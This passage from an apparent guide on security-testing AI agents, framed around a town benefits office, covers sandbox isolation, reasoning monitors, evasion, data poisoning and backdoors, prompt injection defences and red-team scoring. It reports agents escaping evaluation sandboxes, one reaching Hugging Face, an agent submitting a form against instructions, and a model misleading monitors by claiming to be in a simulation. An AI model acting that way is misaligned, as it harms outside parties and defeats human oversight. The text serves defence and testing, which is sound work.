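Cybersecurity tests should have no internet access by default, and their only outside connection should be to the model itself. This rule addresses cases where access was left open on purpose. AISI used to grant access routinely in this kind of test, but now requires a positive reason for it. The rule would have changed nothing at Irregular or OpenAI, where the agents were already supposed to be offline. It also has a drawback, since Anthropic has had to drop some public evaluations and take others offline.

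Testers should also verify the isolation before every evaluation. In the Irregular cases, a simple connection test would probably have revealed the error. Such a test would not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service. To find flaws like these, Anthropic recommends first having the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is adding more barriers so that a break-in at one service no longer gives access to the internet.

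Confirming that a task is solvable removes a common reason for agents to test boundaries, though it doesn't strengthen the boundaries themselves. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks played a part in all three kinds of failure. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Even ExploitGym's developers could not always tell whether a flaw was exploitable, so it also helps to give the agent a way to give up, which the January model lacked. The benefits agent should be able to pass a hopeless application to a caseworker, both in the test and in use.

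Anthropic also wants prompts to state what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as simulated. This advice mainly addresses the Irregular failure. It would also have helped at AISI, where OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. Instructions are still weak protection. In one of the October cases, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

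Live monitoring helps against all three failures because it can end a run after the boundary has failed. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It had such monitors in July but did not run them on these evaluations. However, monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tried some of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 package case, they missed the behaviour because they too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the same behaviour reliably.

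An alert also has to lead to a decision. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had applied that rule to the alert of 27 June, they would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

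## External manipulation and the defences against it

Rule 4 is mainly about outsiders interfering with the system, whereas in the incidents of 2026 AI agents harmed outsiders. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, classifies such interference by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by whether the attack occurs during training or targets a finished system.

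### Goals, access and knowledge

The taxonomy lists four goals an attacker may have. An integrity attack makes a system work against its purpose and produce the result the attacker wants, such as a payment the applicant isn't entitled to. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, such as a former partner's address. An availability attack stops other people from using the system, for instance by uploading documents that keep the benefits agent busy for hours. Misuse, which applies to systems that generate text or images, means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce, as when an applicant talks the agent into drafting a fake letter from a landlord.

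Potential attackers have very different levels of access to the system. An applicant controls the documents the agent reads and can answer its questions. An employee of the supplier may be able to change the model or the code around it. Someone who has never heard of the town can publish web pages that end up in the language model's training data.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's internal numbers and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Most applicants have only black-box access, but the office shouldn't rely on that for protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Attackers can also develop an attack on their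 own model, and it will often work on someone else's. If the supplier built the agent on a model that anyone can download, attackers can practise on that same model.

The taxonomy leaves out ordinary break-ins, such as logging in with a caseworker's stolen password. Rule 4 covers these too, so the office needs conventional security tests as well.

### Accidents, misuse and lawful gaming

NIST's definition of an integrity attack requires "deliberate interference", which excludes accidents such as a smudge on a payslip. A reviewer may not be able to tell from a single log entry whether a smudge was deliberate, but probably could from forty payslips with the same smudge.

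Misuse by a permitted user is also different from manipulation. A caseworker who looks up a neighbour's file out of curiosity abuses their position, but the agent works as designed, and the office can deal with this through permissions and logs. If the caseworker tricks the agent into opening a file that their own account cannot open, that is manipulation, even though it comes from inside the office.

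Gaming a rule lawfully means using it as written. If claims below 200 euros skip caseworker review, an applicant who chooses a 195-euro refrigerator to avoid review has not interfered with anything. A clerk would apply the limit in the same way, and an office that dislikes the result has to change the limit.

An applicant who rewords a true claim to score better is harder to classify. Suppose the refrigerator really is broken. An applicant who truthfully adds that insulin is spoiling has given a better reason, as any welfare adviser would recommend. Now suppose applicants discover that the agent approves more claims containing the words "acute hardship", and they add the phrase wherever it is arguably true. The agent has a flaw, because the phrase adds no fact, but the applicants have done nothing they couldn't do in a letter to a clerk. Finally, an applicant might add a string of meaningless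 characters that happens to raise the approval rate. No clerk would treat the string as a reason, so this is manipulation even though the claim is true.

A workable test is whether the text influences the decision through what it tells the reader about the case. Under this test, overstating the rent is ordinary fraud, and the remedy is to check the rent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reason similarly about software that ranks job applicants. A malicious résumé can still raise its own ranking under their safer designs, but they point out that an unusually good-looking one could do the same.

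The test leaves some cases unclear. Vassilev and colleagues count masks, deepfakes and videos of other people as attacks on the face recognition service ID.me, although some of these might also fool a clerk. In the second half of 2020, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to deceive its identity checks to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. If software is supposed to recognise forgeries, testers should try forgeries on it, whether or not they call them attacks. The "acute hardship" problem belongs in the reliability test, where testers can check that two honest descriptions of the same facts lead to the same decision. The distinction matters more when the office decides whether to penalise an applicant.

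### Evasion

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained system misjudges it. If the benefits office's agent uses an image model to read scanned payslips, an applicant could use the upload form to submit a scan with changes that a caseworker would not notice but that alter the income the model reads. Researchers described evasion attacks on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks, the type of model behind most current machine learning.

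A likely explanation is that models learn any pattern that helps predict the right answer, including patterns that people don't use. Perhaps a faint background texture happened to accompany low incomes in the training examples. Honest applicants don't alter the texture, so the model does well on ordinary payslips, but an attacker can easily add it. A white-box attacker doesn't have to guess which pixels to change. Developers calculate how to adjust the model's numbers to reduce its errors, and the attacker can use the same calculation to work out how to adjust the pixels to increase them.

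Many real attackers use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-website detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 of them as evasion attempts, which used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images.

#### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on its examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the worst case the target instead:

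min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input such as a scanned payslip, y is the correct answer, and f_θ is the model with internal numbers θ. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from a permitted set Δ, for example all changes too faint to see. E is the average over the training examples. The attacker looks for the permitted change that causes the largest loss (the inner maximum), and the developer looks for the model with the lowest average loss under those changes (the outer minimum).

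For large networks, developers can only approximate the inner maximum. In adversarial training, they run an attack on a training example, then train the model on the altered example with the correct answer. The attack usually changes the pixels step by step to increase the loss, bringing the change back into Δ whenever it leaves. This restricts the model to features that still predict the answer after the attacker's change, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and the model usually becomes less accurate on unaltered inputs. Training also takes much more computation because the developer has to run the attack repeatedly. The method protects only against changes like those in Δ, so a model trained against faint changes to every pixel may still fail on an image with a coffee stain.

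#### A guarantee within a radius

Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, one can say only that a particular attack found no harmful change. Randomized smoothing does provide a proof. Others had proposed the method, and the 2019 paper proved the best possible guarantee for it.

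The method works with any classifier, for example one that sorts payslips into "income low enough" and "income too high". Software makes many copies of the scan, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, pA the probability of the most frequent answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the scan smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

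R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution (the bell curve). The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the classifier classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "income too high" and 10% as "income low enough". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

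The noisy copies form a cloud around the original scan, and the attacker's change shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case, a straight boundary separates the two answers and the attacker moves the cloud directly towards it. If 90% of the copies are on one side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacker has to move the cloud by 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 before the two answers are equally common.

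This is a small distance. An attacker could change 100 pixels by about 16 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5, without affecting the result. But turning a single pixel from white to black is a change of size 1, which the guarantee doesn't cover, although the answer might well stay the same. Stronger noise increases the radius but also hides the content. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, using a model that classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. For a radius of 3, they could guarantee 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. Large images tolerate more noise, which helps somewhat with scanned documents. Smoothing is also slow, because the software can't calculate pA and pB exactly and has to estimate them by running the classifier many times for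 each input.

#### What has followed

Both methods are now old, but nothing has clearly replaced them. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still ranks adversarial training as the strongest defence in practice and randomized smoothing as the source of the best guarantees. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers defeated many other defences by tailoring attacks to each one. They defeated ten methods of detecting altered inputs, then seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, and later all 13 in another group. The same paper says that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, and that the certified radius in randomized smoothing is typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

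Guarantees are harder still for language models, because smoothing counts votes for a few fixed answers and a language model writes sentences. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that process both images and text. It uses a classifier to compare the outputs, and the guarantee holds only if that classifier's error rate stays within a known limit. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that certification mostly suits the individual components that process images. For the benefits agent, a certificate might cover the step that reads the scan but not the decision to pay. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, adds that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure, which makes it hard even to define success.

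The office can probably protect itself better with a check outside the model. If it compares the income on the payslip with what the employer reported to the tax authority, fooling the image model is no longer enough to get a false income accepted.

### Poisoning

Poisoning means tampering with the data or components used to build a system. The benefits agent is exposed to it in several places. The language model's developer probably collected much of the training text from the public web. The supplier may have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps the office's past cases. The supplier may also have downloaded ready-made components, such as the model that reads scans.

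Most documented cases of real-world poisoning involve systems that kept learning from the public after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than a day because users had taught it to post offensive messages. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter. An agent that retrained itself every week on new applications would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

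Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger are very unlikely to include it by chance.

#### How few documents suffice

Earlier research assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, with the largest experiments of this kind at the time. Most of the team came from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British institute for data science and AI.

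Researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model received about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, which came to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the amount of clean text. They trained 72 models in total, three for each of the 24 combinations.

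The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The team also used fine-tuning to plant a trigger that made Meta's downloadable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For the Llama model, this held even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

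One person with a few websites could publish 250 documents, so the size of a model's training set offers little protection. But the study doesn't show that 250 documents could make the benefits agent pay a fraudster. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The largest model they trained is also small by current standards.

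The fine-tuning result is more relevant to the office. If the supplier fine-tunes the agent on 100,000 past applications, a fraud ring that submitted a few hundred of them might be able to plant a trigger despite the far larger number of honest applications. However, the ring would not control the decisions recorded with its applications, and poisoning usually takes more examples without that control.

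#### Provenance and signatures

Developers can try to filter out poisoned documents, but finding 250 of them among hundreds of millions is very difficult. They can also record the data's provenance, meaning where each part came from and who has changed it. For the benefits agent, this record would at least show whether the supplier trained the agent on documents that applicants uploaded.

Provenance records are useful only if the files haven't changed since the records were made. Many large datasets are just lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that publishers release a cryptographic hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content. Anyone who downloads the data can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A digital signature also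 proves who issued the file, which helps if an attacker could replace the published hash as well. Developers can sign models and software libraries in the same way. The office should also record the hashes of everything it tested and compare them at rollout to detect any component swapped in between.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a file is harmless, since a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign a poisoned model. Tools that search finished models for backdoors mostly assume a fixed trigger pattern, and theorists have described backdoors that no such search could find. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the rest of the system to limit the harm from the model's outputs.

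### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model is supposed to read only as data, such as a hidden line in a PDF that tells the agent to approve a claim. The attacker needs no mathematics or access to the training data, and may not be the applicant. For example, a landlord could hide such a line in a letter that an honest tenant then uploads.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. SQL injection is an old attack on databases. A careless website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, which lets the visitor type something that the database executes. Programmers solved the problem by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never executes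 the input.

Language models do not separate instructions from data. The office's instructions, the applicant's letter and the earlier conversation reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model computes a likely next token from all of them. The supplier can put a label such as "untrusted document" in front of the letter. Because the label is only more text in the same sequence, it makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the letter but does not rule it out.

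Other defences inside the model have the same weakness. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions over anything in a document, or add a filter that looks for suspicious text. A filter that blocks known phrases is easy to avoid because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A filter that uses a second language model is better, but it can be manipulated too. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises buyers to beware of products that claim to stop it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current type of language model.

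### Limiting what the agent can do

Many current designs therefore assume that some injections will succeed and limit the consequences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. David C recommends a simpler version, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An applicant may submit a claim and see their own file, but may not approve payments or open other people's files, so an agent that has read the applicant's payslip shouldn't be able to approve payments or open those files either. The benefits agent breaks this rule because its job is to read uploads and then approve payments.

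Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict an agent in different ways. The table applies them to the benefits office.

| Design | Example in the benefits office | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and does not see the results | The agent turns "Where is my money?" into a status lookup | Make it pick the wrong action from the list |
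| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its steps before it reads untrusted text | The agent plans to read a payslip and then write a note in the file | Change what the note says |
| Map-reduce: isolated models read one document each, and the system combines their restricted answers | Each model returns one payslip's income as a number | Falsify the number for that payslip |
| Dual model: one model has tools, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | The model with tools files a letter as "item 1" without seeing its content | Falsify what the reading model extracts from the letter |
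| Code, then execute: the model writes a program in advance, which then processes the documents | The program fetches a payslip, has a model without tools extract the income, and saves the result | Falsify the income |
| Context minimisation: the system removes the user's text before the model writes its reply | The agent turns a question into a database query and answers from the result alone | Influence the query |

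The office could combine several of these defences. A model without tools would read each document separately and fill in a short form with the monthly income as a number, the date, and the type of appliance from a fixed list. Ordinary software would reject any other output, compare the entries with the entitlement rules, and either approve the payment or send the case to a caseworker. A hidden instruction to approve the claim would then have no effect by itself, because the form has no field for approval. An injection could still make the model report an income of 600 euros instead of 2,600, but a forged payslip could do the same, and a check with the tax authority would expose both.

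This arrangement also protects the case files, because the reading model never receives them and so can't reveal an address from them. Ordinary software should send letters only to contact details that the office has already verified, in case a former partner smuggles a document into the victim's file. It can also limit the number of payments to one bank account and the total paid out per day, which would slow a ring using a hundred borrowed identities. David C also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack.

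Using only three fields makes the system less flexible. A doctor's letter that explains an unusual need won't fit into them, so more cases will go to caseworkers. For larger claims, the agent still writes a free-text summary, which an injection could slant, so the caseworker also needs to see the original documents. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded human reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

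Prompt injection is a good reason to build security into the architecture from the start, as rule 4 requires. If a test shows that the agent makes payments when it reads a planted instruction, the supplier can reword the agent's own instructions until that attack fails, but a differently worded attack may still work. Removing the model's power to approve payments is a much bigger change, and it is far cheaper to make before anyone has built the agent. David C adds that a language model may be unsuitable where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

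## How a security test is run and scored

Suppose the supplier delivers the simplest form of the benefits agent, where the language model that reads uploads can also approve payments. Before rollout, the office must find out whether anyone can exploit this. It writes down which attackers it expects and what would count as a successful attack, sets up a copy of the agent in a protected environment, and has testers attack it. The supplier repairs the weaknesses they find, the testers attack again with new material, and someone with the authority to refuse release signs the decision. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends much the same sequence for testing reliability and security together.

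### Attackers, goals and success criteria

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. The office should write it, because the office and its applicants bear the losses. The office will need help from caseworkers, who know what people try, and from the supplier, who knows what each tool can do. Each of the attacker's goals needs a success criterion that two people would apply the same way.

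| Attacker | Goal | What they can reach | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A payment they aren't entitled to | The upload form and the agent's questions | The imitation payment service records a payment because of planted text or an altered scan |
| Fraud ring | Many such payments | The same, under a hundred borrowed identities | An attack that worked once works again under another name |
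| Former partner | The victim's new address | The upload form, or a document that the victim uploads unknowingly | The invented address appears anywhere the attacker could read it |
| Author of a supporting letter | Approval of a larger claim | The text of the letter | Two reviewers agree that the agent's summary would mislead a caseworker |
| Supplier's employee | A hidden change to the software | The software before delivery | A swapped component passes the office's checks |

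The office should set these criteria before the first attack, because people will argue over them afterwards. For example, if the agent pays a forged claim but notes in the file that the document looked odd, the supplier may want to count the attack as failed, even though it succeeded under the criterion in the table.

The choice of criterion for a successful attack can halve the reported success rate. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final message. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but its official rate was 8.5% because in the other cases its final message did not hide the action. Concealment matters when a user reads the agent's reply and can step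 in, but much less when the benefits agent approves 200 euros, since no caseworker reviews the payment.

The threat model also determines how much the testers may know. In that competition, attackers saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks. But attackers in the competition couldn't respond to what the agent said. An applicant can answer the benefits agent's questions and adjust the story each time, so the office's testers should be able to do the same.

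Rule 4 sets no pass mark, so the office has to choose one at this stage. Singapore AISI suggests treating some failures as unacceptable however rarely they occur. If one appears, the developer must fix it and the testers must test again. For other failures, it suggests comparing the system with an earlier version, a similar product or human performance. The benefits office might put leaked addresses and payments triggered by planted text in the first group. It could judge misleading summaries by comparing them with ones caseworkers write.

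### Testing the whole system

Developers of language models publish results of their own security tests, and a supplier may offer these as proof that its agent is safe. Those tests don't cover the office's upload form, tools, payment limit or filters.

The same model can resist prompt injection much better in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An office that saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of using an agent that clicks through a case system.

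Singapore AISI recommends that testers access the system the way its users do, with all its tools, filters and stored history in place. The test copy must also run the version the office intends to release, since a new version of the model or a reworded instruction could change the result.

A system can also be safer than its model, for instance if the check with the tax authority stops a payment after the model has followed planted text. The testers should record both that the model followed the text and that the check stopped the payment, because an agent whose model never followed the text would not have needed the check. They can also switch off one safeguard at a time for some of the attacks, to show how much the office depends on each one and what would happen if the tax authority's service were down.

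### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack comes from an existing collection and is the same for every system. A tester designs an adaptive attack using knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Fixed attacks take little effort to run, are repeatable, and allow fair comparisons between products. But developers can prepare for them, and a real attacker can try something else.

*Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article by the security firm NVISO, gives a typical example. A team built a chatbot that was supposed to keep its internal instructions secret, and tested it with known attack patterns. Two days after launch, a user extracted the instructions with a simple variation that the tests didn't include.

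CAISI measured the difference in an experiment it described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). "Agent hijacking" is its term for prompt injection that arrives in data an agent reads. The experiment used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent works on a legitimate task and comes across data containing instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

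The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than most models. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks against this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. They tested the new attacks on workspace tasks they had set aside, so that an attack could not succeed merely because it fitted the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment they are attacking.

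Both measurements were of the same model. An office that saw only the first result would have thought its agent resisted about nine in ten attacks.

#### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did something similar with 12 well-known defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. (In a jailbreak, the user rather than a third party tries to make the model break its rules.) Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. They had tested with fixed collections of attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that they had not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and against most of the defences they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

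Two of the defences change the text that the model receives. One marks which parts to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted document. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive ones. Three of the four filters that look for suspicious text let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

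Another defence, called MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON attributes them to the document. Attack software succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when given full details of how it works. Secrecy helped the defender a little, but the benefits office would be unwise to count on it.

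Unlike most applicants, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their software could measure how suspicious each attempt looked to the filter. Nasr and colleagues defend this by arguing that a defence isn't secure if a day of rented computing can break it. That standard seems right for defending against a fraud ring, but perhaps too strict for defending against an applicant who wants a single refrigerator. All 12 defences try to steer the model or detect bad text, and none permanently takes a power away from the agent. The results are therefore not evidence against designs in which the model that reads a document cannot pay anyone.

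Adaptive attacks also work better than fixed ones against newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. The strongest adaptive method, which explores many variations and pursues the promising ones, got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests.

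### Who attacks

Attack software usually runs in a loop, in which it proposes a text, measures how close the system came to doing what the attacker wants, keeps the best candidates and varies them. It can make thousands of attempts overnight. People make far fewer attempts but have more varied ideas. In a comparison on some of the 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues found that their software succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 participants in a human competition together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people, since a case counted if any one of them succeeded. Still, an office that used only software would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

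The largest public test of this kind ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the security firm Gray Swan AI offered 171,800 dollars in prizes, and almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings such as shopping and healthcare. They didn't know which model they were attacking. They made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which led an agent to break its rules, for instance by revealing another patient's records. Every model committed at least one violation of every type the organisers had specified.

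Attacks planted in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed into the chat. This puts the benefits agent at greater risk, because it spends most of its time reading outside documents.

The benefits office can't recruit 2,000 attackers, but it may not need that many. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of the later competition. They identified five attack templates that worked across several models and settings with only small changes, and four of them each came from a single person. Two or three good testers with enough time would probably be more useful to the office than a large group of beginners.

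Testers need to develop their attacks against the model the agent uses. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks on each model and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. If the supplier develops its test attacks on a small, cheap model and they fail against the real agent, that is very weak evidence that the agent is secure.

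#### Why the builder should not test alone

The supplier should attack its own agent first, because it knows the design best and weaknesses are cheaper to repair when found early. But it wants to sell the agent, and its tests can easily miss the same weaknesses it overlooked while building it. This can happen even when the supplier is honest. Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their inventors' own tests, but most failed more than 90% of the time when other researchers attacked them.

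Large developers combine several kinds of tester. Anthropic reports on outside red teams (groups that act as attackers), adaptive attacks against each type of product, and a live programme that pays people for the weaknesses they find. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

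The benefits office should hire its outside testers itself, because testers paid by the supplier may go easy on it in the hope of another contract. It should also give them the design documents so they can adapt their attacks to the system. Towns that buy the same agent could share the cost of testing the common parts, but each would still have to test its own forms, limits and connections.

### From attempts to a rate

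In the first round, the testers and their software make 600 attempts on the benefits agent. An attempt is one application that goes through the whole process, from upload to decision. Eighteen attempts meet a success criterion. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts:

18 / 600 = 0.03 = 3%

The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed could try an attack as often as they liked and ask for a verdict only when it looked promising. They made 271,588 tries, asked for 67,634 verdicts and succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate was therefore 3.2% per try, which is the measure the paper uses, or 12.8% per verdict. If the office's testers discard weak drafts before uploading, their 3% is closer to a rate per verdict.

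The rate depends just as much on the quality of the attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the competition, which counted every attempt, including clumsy ones. When the organisers later ran a selection of attacks that had each beaten at least one model, the rate was 2.5%. On a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, it was 4.7%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Each rate applies only to the attacks used, and the office's 3% likewise applies only to its agent against these particular testers.

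An average over different goals can also mislead. CAISI looked separately at five attack tasks, from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but attacks succeeded much more often on some tasks than on others, and the damage they would do varied greatly. Suppose most of the 18 successes against the benefits agent were payments and a few revealed the invented address. Both kinds count equally towards the 3%, although a leaked address does far more harm. The report should therefore give a rate for each goal.

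#### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on another attempt. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. An applicant to the benefits office can easily repeat an attack if the form accepts a new upload after every refusal.

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

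1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and attempts are independent, a fraud ring that makes a hundred attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, which under independence would mean a 38% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some settings withstand almost every attempt while others fall quickly.

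This is only partly reassuring. A fraud ring doesn't need to succeed in every setting. Once it finds an attack that works on the benefits agent, it will reuse that attack under all its other names. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, a hundred claims of 200 euros would bring in about 600 euros on average, but with a reliable attack they could bring in most of 20,000. The testers should therefore repeat each of the 18 successful attacks, perhaps 25 times, and report how often it works.

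#### Who judges success

Ordinary software can check most of the office's criteria. It can look for a payment in the payment log and search outgoing messages for the invented address. The criterion about misleading summaries requires judgement. People are the most reliable judges, according to Singapore AISI, but they are too slow for thousands of cases, so testers often use another language model instead.

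These automatic judges are models too, so they make mistakes and attackers can fool them. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the public competition of 2025, an AI system gave the first verdict and participants could appeal to human experts. The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 passed every apparent success to a panel of three models, which decided by majority. Such a panel removes false alarms but doesn't find successes that the first judge missed. The office's reviewers should also read a random sample of the summaries that the automatic judge labelled harmless.

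### What current models achieve

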